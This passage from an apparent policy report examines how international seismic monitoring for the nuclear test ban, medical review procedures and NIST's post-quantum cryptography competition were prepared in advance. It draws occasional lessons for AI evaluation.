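During the second test, centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, each analysed the data and took turns merging the four lists of events. This was so complicated that the group decided the final system should have a single centre, as North and Stead (2000) explain in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. Participants also found that email worked better than telex. Evaluators who work in parallel in several countries, including the international network of AI evaluators, can have similar trouble merging their results.

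The software for matching signals to events also needed replacing. The traditional method started with a guess at an event's location and searched for combinations of signals that fitted it. NORSAR's alternative covered the globe with a grid of points, calculated when waves from each point would reach each station, and declared an event when enough signals arrived at the right times. In October 1994, during the preliminary phase of the third test, a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Kuril Islands exposed a scaling problem in the older software. The data centre in Arlington switched to a worldwide version of the grid method in March 1996.

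The third test began in 1993 with two analysts working two days a week. From 1 January 1995 the centre ran every day and normally published its list of events within 48 hours. It handled about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system, according to Ringdal's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). After a year, 45 countries were providing data from 42 primary stations, which transmitted continuously, and 85 auxiliary stations, which the centre contacted for more detail about an event.

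The system still fell short of its specification, which called for at least 99% reliability. Key parts needed sturdier or duplicate equipment to achieve this. If 99% reliability means working 99% of the time, it allows less than four days of failure a year. The centre's database broke down for five days in May 1995, and the staff never produced lists for 8 to 14 May. When the database failed again for four days in 1997, they still produced a list for every day.

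The group also wanted to locate events on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. It could not yet do so on every continent, because it first had to calibrate the network by measuring how the rock in each region affected the travel times of seismic waves.

Recruiting participants was harder and took much longer than the group had expected. In 1994 it had planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. Money and technical help from other countries were essential to bringing in new participants. The stations that joined were unevenly spread, so Ringdal had to base many conclusions about performance on the well-covered regions. By early 2000 the test had 60 participating countries but only 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations.

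Even with better software, the centre relied heavily on people. By 2000, analysts were rejecting about half the events that the software proposed, and they had to add roughly a tenth of the events in the final list. In one experiment, two teams that analysed the same data independently disagreed mainly about events near the system's detection limit. The group had learned from earlier tests to plan its evaluation before building anything, and it assigned the evaluation to experts who understood the system but did not run it.

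Many of these problems would not have shown up if the group had tested each part separately. The four centres of 1991 could each analyse seismic data but struggled to agree on one list. No laboratory trial of a seismometer would have revealed how slowly countries would join. Running the system for years also exposed it to events that nobody would have put in a test plan, such as the Kuril earthquake and the snowstorms that shut down the Washington area in January 1996, during which the list still came out on schedule.

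### What the treaty took over

In August 1993 the disarmament conference decided to negotiate a complete ban, and in December it agreed that the negotiators would take the group's work into account. The negotiators based their list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on those in the third test. They chose 120 auxiliary stations from the group's proposal, with some changes, and adopted the single data centre. The test continued after the UN adopted the treaty in September 1996, until the treaty organisation's centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000. The centre also received the software, in stages, until 2002.

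The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, about as many as the experts had recommended in 1958. Some stations were chosen for political reasons. In January 1996 Russia complained that the planned network would monitor its Arctic test site more closely than the American site in Nevada, and asked for stations at the test sites of all five recognised nuclear powers. The five powers agreed on a new primary array about 250 kilometres from the Nevada site and a similar upgrade near China's test site.

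The full International Monitoring System also includes 80 stations that detect radioactive particles and gases, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 that detect sound in the sea. No international group had rehearsed these three networks on anything like the same scale as the seismic network. Experts had to spend part of the negotiations explaining what each method could do. The negotiators included all three, so a method evidently did not need a long rehearsal to get into the treaty. Rehearsal did help make the seismic network ready sooner, though seismology was also the more mature science. The centre in Arlington was producing daily seismic lists in 1995, but it received no data from the treaty's low-frequency sound arrays until December 1999.

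The data centre lists events and filters out those that look natural, but the negotiators left each government to decide for itself whether a country had carried out a nuclear test. This avoids a difficulty that Richards and Zavales see in the early debates, when governments asked technical experts the political question of whether a given ability to detect tests was good enough. But a country without its own seismologists may have to rely on someone else's judgement.

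### North Korea's tests, and a treaty not in force

On 9 October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, which registered a magnitude of 4.1. The monitoring system was incomplete and still in trial operation. Its software listed the event within an hour, without relying on North Korea's announcement, and the head of the organisation informed member states the same day. The seismic data strongly indicated an explosion, but a chemical explosion of that size was possible. Over the following days and weeks, scientists used weather models to trace radioactive xenon back to the area of the test site.

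The network also detected North Korea's five later tests. NORSAR estimated the last and largest, in 2017, at about 250 kilotons. Ringdal and colleagues report that xenon that might have come from the tests was detected after only two of the five, in 2013 and 2017. These were fairly easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests and used the same site each time. They provide little evidence about how well the network would detect a small explosion muffled in a cavity at an unexpected site.

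Locating events accurately took longer. From 1999 NORSAR hosted five annual workshops on calibration, and the centre in Vienna gradually built the results into its processing. Accuracy matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, and inspectors who search the wrong area may find nothing.

No inspection can take place until the treaty comes into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The monitoring system runs anyway because the countries that signed the treaty set up a commission in 1996 to build it in advance. By November 2021, 303 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories had been certified. Norway's parliament told its own experts to act as if the treaty were already in force.

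The data have other uses, which give governments a reason to keep paying for the network. Earthquake agencies used the lists from the third test to improve their records, and the network supplied data during the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Governments can consult the results today, but they cannot use them to demand entry to a suspected test site. Even once the treaty is in force, an inspection will need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

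### Why the participants think it worked

Dahlman (2013), who chaired the group from 1983 until the end, gives his reasons in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* The group had long mandates and chose its own leaders, and it had only two chairmen in 20 years, whereas international bodies normally rotate the post. Its formal place under the disarmament conference linked it to the negotiators and made it easier for governments to invest in stations and send experts. The group officially met for four weeks a year, but hundreds of people worked on the system in their own countries.

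Ringdal and colleagues also cite the political mood after the Cold War and the trust that had grown within the group. Each country paid for its own part in the third test, and the United States contributed the most. Its data centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

The people who give these reasons also led the work. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years, Mykkeltveit led the planning of the third test, and Console attended the group's first session. They know what happened, but they have an interest in how the story is told, and they cannot show that a group with shorter mandates or less money would have failed. PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, states in a review of the NORSAR book that American and Soviet records checked after the Cold War showed that NORSAR had recorded every test. That is too generous if it means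 NORSAR noticed every test, given what happened to the Ukrainian explosion.

It is also unclear whether the work had to take 20 years. The group needed only about three and a half years from the end of the second test, in June 1991, to full operation of the third. The negotiators had about three years between the decision to start talks and the treaty's adoption. A team that started from nothing in 1993 would probably have been late, but starting in 1976 was probably earlier than the technical work required. Progress before 1991 depended partly on better computers and on Soviet willingness to share data. The early years did produce a sound basic design and a group of experts from rival countries who were used to working together.

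Others have wanted to copy the model. VERTIC (2019), a non-profit that works on treaty verification, planned consultations in four regions on a similar group for nuclear disarmament. Dahlman had proposed a looser network of scientists for the same purpose. He acknowledged that no established political forum existed for it to report to. He thought that having one had helped his own group succeed.

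### VEREX and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking whether they comply. In September 1991 its members set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to examine possible ways of checking from a scientific and technical standpoint. VEREX held four two-week meetings in 1992 and 1993. It assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance, sampling and inspections, and concluded that none would be enough on its own but some combinations could be useful. A few countries tried out inspections, but the group never rehearsed a complete system.

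The members then began negotiating a binding agreement on verification in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not help catch cheats and would put national security and companies' secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and VEREX's technical work did not lead to a verification regime.

Much of the difference came from what could be measured. A nuclear explosion sends out waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away, but a biological weapons programme sends out no such signal. Its equipment may be the same as a vaccine factory's, so inspectors have to work out what people intend to do with it. Small quantities matter too, because a country can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Seismologists could calculate how large an explosion had to be for their network to have a 90% chance of detecting and locating it, then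 check the calculation against real earthquakes. VEREX could describe the strengths and weaknesses of each measure, but had no comparable way to calculate how often a combination of them would catch a violator.

Both cases depended on politics as well as measurement. Seismologists could meet the American standard of 1963 by the end of that decade, yet governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. In the biological case, the American objections about security and trade secrets would have remained even if the inspections had been more reliable.

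The two causes are hard to separate, because poor measurement made verification politically harder to accept. Seismologists can monitor a test site from another country, but biological inspectors have to enter laboratories and factories, and AI evaluators similarly depend on access. Test-ban negotiators also had some of their worst disagreements over entry, such as the 1963 dispute about the number of inspections. The measurement problem probably explains why VEREX had no equivalent of the seismic network, while politics better explains when each set of negotiations succeeded or failed.

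A longer rehearsal might still have helped. Several years of trial inspections could have shown how often inspectors raised false alarms and how much confidential information companies lost, two questions people were still arguing about in 2001.

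## Writing review procedures before the first application: three cases from medicine

The seismologists prepared for a decision by running equipment for years. Medical regulators have prepared more cheaply, by writing down how they will judge a new treatment or test before anyone applies to use one. They settle which questions an applicant must answer, what evidence will count, who decides, and which legal power the decision rests on, so the procedure is ready when the first application arrives. AISI did this on a small scale when it wrote scoring rules and a draft report before a model arrived, and AI companies did it when they set thresholds in advance.

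The benefit is easiest to see by splitting up the time a regulator needs:

time to a decision = time to agree the rules + time to review what is already known + time to review what is new

A regulator can do the first two parts before any application arrives. The third has to wait for a real application, and it takes more work if that application differs from the one the regulator imagined.

### Gene therapy: questions written before there was a patient

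In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave genetically modified cells to two patients with a blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. The treatment had no effect on them, but it alarmed other researchers and the public. Two years later a presidential commission suggested that the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) review such experiments. The RAC advised the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on the safety of laboratory work with altered DNA, and had less to do by then because the work had proved generally safe.

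The RAC's working group on gene therapy had 15 members: four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two experts in public policy. At its first meeting, on 12 October 1984, it discussed a 13-page draft called "Points to Consider". NIH asked for public comments in January 1985, received 15, and published the final text on 19 August. The process took ten months, according to Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Walters chaired the group, but the paper's account follows published minutes and notices.

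Pink Sheet's *NIH rDNA Human Gene Therapy "Points to Consider" Draft Document* reported at the time that the group wanted researchers to describe possible side effects, compare the cost of gene therapy with that of other treatments, and explain how they would choose patients, obtain their consent and protect their privacy. W. French Anderson, an NIH researcher in the group, set out the main scientific conditions in the National Academies' *Human Gene Therapy* (1986). The new gene had to reach the right cells, stay there and produce enough of the missing substance to help, and the procedure must not harm the cells or the patient. Researchers first had to show this in tissue cultures and animals.

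Over lunch on 1 April 1985, three members of the group drafted a statement that the RAC would consider changes to a patient's own body cells but would not "at present" consider changes that children would inherit. Other members adjusted the wording, and the rule stayed in force until 2019. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, quoted it in 2015 as one reason for opposing gene editing in human embryos.

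In 1986 researchers expected the first trials that same year, but the first protocol (the detailed plan of a trial) did not come before the RAC until 1988. Steven Rosenberg, a cancer researcher at NIH, submitted it. He wanted to put a marker gene into patients' immune cells to track the cells. The gene was not meant to treat anyone.

Rosenberg recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the committee's first vote was split, and that in October 1988 NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, said he wanted unanimity. Rosenberg's team supplied more data and won approval in December by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate, which caused several more months of delay. The team treated its first patient on 22 May 1989. Walters and colleagues date the review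 by the RAC and its subcommittee to January 1989, so Rosenberg's December vote may have been the subcommittee's.

The "Points to Consider" already listed the questions to ask, so the reviewers could spend their time on the data, though evidently nobody had decided how many votes were enough. If the RAC had started drafting its questions only when Rosenberg applied, the ten months of drafting would probably have added to the other delays. The reviewers also used what they learned to revise the document in 1989. In September 1990, Anderson and colleagues at NIH began the first approved treatment, on a girl whose immune system lacked a vital enzyme.

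The document was never a federal regulation. NIH could require the researchers it funded to follow it, but privately funded researchers could choose whether to submit their plans. From 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had sole responsibility for approving trials. Researchers could apply to it in confidence, while the RAC continued to discuss novel protocols in public.

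Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus. It carried a gene for a liver enzyme that he did not make properly. The virus set off a severe immune reaction. The RAC had reviewed the plan publicly before the trial began, but the FDA later found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier participants.

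Reviewers can ask about side effects before a trial, but once it is running they depend on researchers to tell them what happens, so good questions beforehand cannot make up for missing reports. In *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), an NIH working group made recommendations on how to review protocols and how to report and respond to serious harm.

As gene therapy became more familiar, the case for a special public review weakened. According to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, an outside committee found that existing regulators could handle most trials, and in 2016 NIH limited the RAC to reviewing unusual ones. The RAC's role ended three years later.

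### Pandemic vaccines: assessing a stand-in

European regulators expected another influenza pandemic and knew how to make influenza vaccines, but could not know which strain would cause the pandemic. A normal assessment can take 210 days, long enough for a pandemic to peak before a vaccine is approved. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, began preparing in 2003. Its *Pandemic report and lessons learned* (2011) describes the procedure it developed for "mock-up" vaccines.

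A company first makes a vaccine from a strain few people have been exposed to, using the same ingredients and process it would use in a pandemic. It tests this stand-in on volunteers and submits the results to the EMA. If the EMA is satisfied, the company receives a licence it can use only once a pandemic has begun. The company then replaces the stand-in strain with the pandemic strain and submits data on the change. The method assumes that vaccines made from the two strains will produce similar immune responses and side effects in similar people.

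GlaxoSmithKline submitted its file for Pandemrix, a mock-up vaccine, in February 2007. The European Medicines Agency's *CHMP Assessment Report for Pandemrix* (2008) explains that the vaccine used a strain of H5N1 bird flu from Vietnam, even though the agency thought this strain was very unlikely to cause the next pandemic. The reviewers sent questions in May 2007, the company answered at the end of October, and the agency's committee gave a favourable opinion on 21 February 2008. By the time a new H1N1 virus appeared in April 2009, Europe had licensed four mock-up vaccines.

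The reviewers then worked in two-week cycles, examining data on the new strain as the companies produced it. GlaxoSmithKline formally applied to change the strain on 22 September, and the committee was able to approve the change two days later only because its experts had been reading the data for weeks. Manufacturers had also started production and printed labels before the review ended. The European Commission authorised the vaccine on 29 September, five months after the virus was discovered.

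The best evidence of the time saved comes from a second GlaxoSmithKline vaccine, Arepanrix. It contained the same virus strain and booster ingredient, but the company made it in Quebec instead of Dresden and had no approved European mock-up file for it.

| | Pandemrix | Arepanrix |
|---|---|---|
| European mock-up licence | May 2008 | None |
| Favourable opinion on the H1N1 vaccine | 24 September 2009 | 20 January 2010 |
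| European authorisation | 29 September 2009 | March 2010 |

The two opinions came 118 days apart, but the mock-up file probably saved less time than that, because Europe already had vaccines by October and the second opinion was less urgent. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment Report for Arepanrix* notes that Canada authorised Arepanrix on 21 October 2009, only 22 days after Europe authorised Pandemrix.

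American and Australian regulators had approved H1N1 vaccines before 24 September without a mock-up. The FDA treated the pandemic strain as a change to existing seasonal vaccines, using a procedure it followed every year. *An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States* attributes this partly to H1N1 viruses already being a familiar type. So the FDA also relied on a procedure written in advance, but one it kept in practice through routine work. The mock-up would have had a clearer advantage in a pandemic of H5N1, which had not circulated among people.

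The mock-up did help Europe use a vaccine that needed less virus material. Pandemrix contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, so each dose needed only a quarter of the viral protein in a seasonal dose. Manufacturers could therefore make more doses from the same amount of protein when the whole world wanted vaccine at once.

The stand-in also fitted the real pandemic less well by age. The original licence for Pandemrix covered only people aged 18 to 60, because the company had too little data on anyone else. Yet nearly 80% of H1N1 cases in Europe were in people under 30, and the median age of those infected at home was 13, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory note on scientific considerations regarding the licensing of pandemic A(H1N1)v vaccines* (2009). Regulators had to give cautious advice on children and pregnant women until more results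 arrived.

### A harm that appeared only after mass use

More than 30 million people in Europe received the Pandemrix vaccine, which Finland began using on 12 October 2009. In December, the Finnish sleep specialist Markku Partinen suspected a link between the vaccine and a child's narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* recounts that Finnish neurologists discussed the link in February 2010, but that it became public only in August, long after Europe's vaccination campaigns had ended.

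Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase*, studied every child in Finland born between 1991 and 2005. Vaccinated children developed narcolepsy at 12.7 times the rate of unvaccinated ones. The vaccine accounted for about one extra case per 16,000 people vaccinated at ages 4 to 19. News reports could have made parents and doctors quicker to notice symptoms in vaccinated children, so the main analysis covered only the period up to the day before the story broke. The exact risk is less certain because the estimate is based on 46 vaccinated and 7 unvaccinated cases, and an English study found a lower risk, about 1 in 53,000 doses.

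The trials before the pandemic had almost no chance of revealing this. If a harm strikes a fraction p of people, the chance of seeing at least one case among n volunteers is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each mock-up vaccine had been given to between 500 and 5,000 people. At a risk of 1 in 16,000 per child, even 5,000 children would have given only a 27% chance of at least one case, and most of the volunteers were adults. The agency also required each company to follow 9,000 people after the vaccine came into use, which would give a 43% chance if all of them were children. A 95% chance would require about 48,000 children. Doctors might well have attributed a single case to coincidence, because some children develop narcolepsy without a vaccine.

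Even a larger trial of the H5N1 stand-in might have missed the harm. Nohynek and colleagues could not tell how much the adjuvant contributed. If the H1N1 strain played a part, a trial of the stand-in would not have revealed the full risk, however many volunteers it had.

The EMA acknowledged this weakness in September 2009, when it wrote that regulators could assess rare reactions specific to the new strain only during extensive use. It gave countries a list of conditions to watch for, but the list did not include narcolepsy because nobody had reported it after a vaccination before. Finland could confirm the link quickly because it already kept national records that connected each person's vaccinations and diagnoses.

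### Diagnostic tests: South Korea and the United States

In May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from the Middle East and visited three hospitals before anyone realised he had Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a dangerous coronavirus infection. The resulting outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) reports that five patients passed the virus to 153 others, so finding infected people early would have prevented many cases.

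Too few laboratories could test for the disease. The national disease control agency did all the testing until 30 May, when 17 local government centres also began testing. Five commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. Testing kept growing in early June even as the number of patients fell. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* explains that this was because earlier testing had not met the need.

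Korean medical experts recommended copying an American law. Congress had passed it after the 2001 anthrax letter attacks to let the FDA authorise unapproved medical products during a declared emergency. South Korea added two clauses to its medical device rules that let its drug regulator waive the normal examination of a test kit at the disease control agency's request. The regulator first used this power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests, so officials had already tried the procedure when COVID-19 arrived.

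South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. Officials opened the emergency procedure that month and authorised the first commercial kit on 4 February, though *COVID-19 in South Korea* gives the date as 7 February. The country could soon process more than 15,000 tests a day, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. By 15 March four kits were on the market, and by 28 March laboratories had tested 369,530 people.

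The FDA also authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had developed the kit and sent it to state laboratories. Many of them found that one component gave unreliable results, which the CDC acknowledged publicly on 12 February.

Other American laboratories could not simply take over. Hospitals normally use many tests they developed themselves without asking the FDA. But after the government declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency authorisation first, so a procedure meant to speed up testing added a step. On 29 February the FDA changed its policy and let qualified laboratories start using their own tests while they applied.

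By 25 February the United States had tested 425 people and South Korea more than 35,000, according to figures Kim quotes from a congressional hearing. South Korea had tested over 80 times as many people, with about a sixth of the population.

Kim argues that each country built its law around the crisis that produced it. Americans had wanted to hand out drugs quickly after a terrorist attack, while Koreans had wanted to find infected people. This fits the later authorisation of new vaccines, which was quick in the United States and slower in South Korea. But the American law already covered tests. *Development of Medical Countermeasures to Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* records that the FDA used it for a CDC MERS test after an emergency declaration in May 2013, two years before South Korea's outbreak. The law's history also doesn't explain why the CDC's kit was faulty. The more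 direct cause was that the United States depended on one kit and had no quick way to permit alternatives.

The size of South Korea's outbreak explains part of the gap in the counts. In late February a cluster of infections linked to a church made the country the second most affected in the world, so doctors there had many more people to test. The outbreak does not explain the early authorisation, which came when the country had only a few cases.

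South Korea also had a capable biotechnology industry, and officials asked companies for test kits as soon as scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. Without those companies, officials would have had little to authorise under the new power. But the United States also had a large diagnostics industry and skilled hospital laboratories, so industry alone does not explain the difference. In February 2020 Korean companies also had a quick route to approval and a government that wanted their products.

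The effect of the law is hardest to separate from that of recent experience, because MERS led to both. MERS also led to more isolation wards and a public that took precautions seriously, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. But *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts thought the preparation had fallen short, partly because the government had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases.

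The emergency power was probably necessary for South Korea's speed, since private companies could not otherwise have sold new kits within weeks. It was not sufficient, because the United States had a similar power and used it on the same day. Comparing two countries cannot show how much of the difference each cause explains.

Moving quickly also carried a risk. *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* reports that South Korea authorised the kits without clinical validation, meaning proof on patients that they gave accurate results. Researchers compared the four kits only after laboratories were using them. The American experience shows that a faulty kit can cause serious problems, although any single failure does less damage when there are several suppliers.

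### What regulators can settle early

Questions can stay useful for a long time if they do not depend on the details of a case. The gene therapy group could ask about side effects, consent and animal evidence without knowing which disease researchers would treat first. Regulators can also agree on formats in advance. The EMA had told vaccine makers what to submit, and could publish instructions for doctors and patients in 23 languages within days of a favourable opinion.

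Legal powers are harder to get right, because lawmakers tend to design them for the last emergency. South Korea's clauses covered only medical devices, so officials could not use them for vaccines or drugs. Europe's mock-up licences depended on the World Health Organization declaring a full pandemic, which it based on how widely the virus was spreading. The EMA later recommended that the triggers also depend on how severe the disease was. The American rule on hospital laboratories delayed testing, although nobody had intended it to. When a procedure is written in advance, someone therefore needs the authority to change it quickly.

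No regulator could have known the pandemic strain in 2007 or detected the narcolepsy risk in a few thousand volunteers. But regulators can arrange beforehand to find out quickly, with measures such as linked health records, a duty to report harm during a trial, and laboratories ready to expand. The EMA also wanted companies to test more strains in every group likely to need a vaccine, so that the next stand-in would be a better guide.

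Writing a procedure takes little effort compared with building a monitoring network. Fifteen people produced the gene therapy questions over a few meetings, so starting early can be worthwhile even if most of the work becomes obsolete. Mock-up vaccines take more effort, because companies have to develop them and run trials for a pandemic that may never come. Only three companies now hold European licences for such vaccines, according to *The Road to Readiness*.

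## How early test methods become standards

A single regulator can use a written procedure for years, as NIH did with the gene therapy questions. Getting outsiders to trust one team's test takes more work. The team has to publish its method in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat it, and those laboratories have to try it and compare results. Experts then agree on the text of a standard, and buyers or lawmakers decide whether anyone has to follow it.

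*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) quotes NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which defines a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised professional body. NIST has worked on standards for encryption and face recognition, and in both cases testing began years before governments needed the results.

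### The post-quantum competition

Banks, websites and governments rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets anyone check a digital signature. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve such problems quickly. Nobody had such a computer then, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has one today.

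NIST started looking for replacements anyway, and its *Workshops and Timeline* dates the formal call for proposals to 20 December 2016. Entrants had to publish working code and a full description of their scheme. NIST announced in advance that it would judge entries mainly on security, then on speed and size. It defined five levels of security by comparison with existing codes, so that every team aimed at the same targets. NIST received 82 entries by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69.

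| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First selection | 4 chosen, 4 sent to a fourth round |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | Fourth-round selection | 1 (HQC) |

Anyone could try to break the candidates, and the rival teams had an obvious reason to. NIST held five conferences on the results and let teams submit improved versions between rounds before it issued the standards.

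Two of the three standards, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In simplified form, a user picks a secret list of numbers, s, and publishes A and b, where

b = A × s + e (mod q)

A is a table of random numbers, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. Anyone could work out s with school algebra if there were no errors, but with them, nobody knows a practical way to do it when the lists are long. ML-KEM and ML-DSA give A a repeating pattern to save space, which makes their lattices "structured". The third standard, SLH-DSA, instead produces signatures from hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that nobody can reverse them.

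### How public testing broke Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme, was one of the seven finalists. Its security depended on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered the secret key of the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. NIST left Rainbow out of its selection that July.

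SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on shared keys, got further, and NIST sent it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Each user's secret was a route between elliptic curves, and each user also had to publish a few extra points on those curves. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium showed that these points could be used to recover the secret. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core and used a theorem published in 1997, before SIKE was designed.

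Hardly anyone had to replace either scheme in a hurry, because NIST had not made them standards. Google and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had tried a version of SIKE on real connections in 2019, but they had combined it with a conventional encryption scheme, so an attacker would have had to break both.

Rainbow dated from 2005 and SIKE's basic design from 2011, and both were broken only after more than four years of the competition. If NIST had finished in three years, it could have standardised a scheme that a laptop can break. The winners also warrant caution, because surviving several years of attacks is good evidence of security but not proof.

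### New attacks from AI models

In 2026 the lattice standards faced a new kind of attacker, an AI model. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on structured lattices, based on results that an internal Claude model had discovered. AI models also wrote proofs that a computer could check. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger.

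An attack whose computing needs grow more slowly with size can still need more computing than older attacks at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, found that the new attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA would need more computing than older ones. The group said improvements could change this and recommended combining algorithms based on different mathematics. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences yet but did lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

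NIST had already been looking for alternatives. It chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. In 2022 it also asked for more signature schemes, because most of its first choices used structured lattices. Nine of the submitted schemes reached a third round in May 2026, which should last about two years (Smith, 2026, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*). ML-KEM is still the only one of the published standards that lets two computers agree on a key.

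AI models have also found weaknesses in the older codes. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the methods, and say the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the flaws. US agencies had said three days earlier that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to the new standards.

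NIST developed its standards to prepare for quantum computers, and they are now also the remedy for flaws that AI models found. The first standards came seven years and eight months after the call for proposals. If NIST had started only after the announcements of December 2026 and taken as long, it would have finished in August 2034. It could probably have worked faster in an emergency, but there would have been less time to find the flaws in schemes like Rainbow and SIKE.

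### Getting people to switch

Before newly standardized codes can replace the old ones, companies have to build them into products, and customers have to buy and install those products. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST says past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. Counting from August 2024, a similar transition would end between 2034 and 2044.

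*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out which old algorithms must be replaced and with what. NIST plans to discourage use of the vulnerable ones after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035. A presidential order of June 2026 sets earlier dates for the most important federal systems.

| Deadline | Who | What they should have done |
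|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Moved their own systems |
| From 2027 | Sellers of new US national security systems | Built in support for the new algorithms |
| End of 2030 | US agencies, for priority systems | Switched to new ways of agreeing keys |
| End of 2031 | US agencies, for priority systems | Switched to new signatures |
| 2031 | British organisations, for high-priority systems | Switched (recommended) |
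| 2035 | US agencies, and British organisations | Finished (recommended in Britain) |

These dates may change. NIST said on 3 December 2026 that it would publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms, but it has not yet given new dates.

Even 2035 may be late for some data, because spies can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have the means. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Data is at risk if

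x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years until its owner finishes switching, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old code. Suppose that in 2026 an agency holds records that must stay secret for 10 years after it sends them, and that it will finish switching in 2035. Then x + y is 19. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* puts mainstream estimates of z at 5 to 20 years, and Google has said that a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive as soon as 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*. Nearly all of these estimates would leave some of the records exposed. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, told reporters that even the 2031 deadline was "way too late", as FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize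 quantum-ready migration plans* reports.

American agencies were badly prepared for the new cryptography when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress, examined 24 of them. None had tested it in its own systems, and 18 said they lacked the expertise to list where they used the old kind, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. The government expects the move to cost about $7.1 billion for priority systems, much of it for replacing old equipment that cannot run the new algorithms. According to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*, the audit covered February 2024 to September 2025, so it cannot show whether the order of June 2026 has sped up the move.

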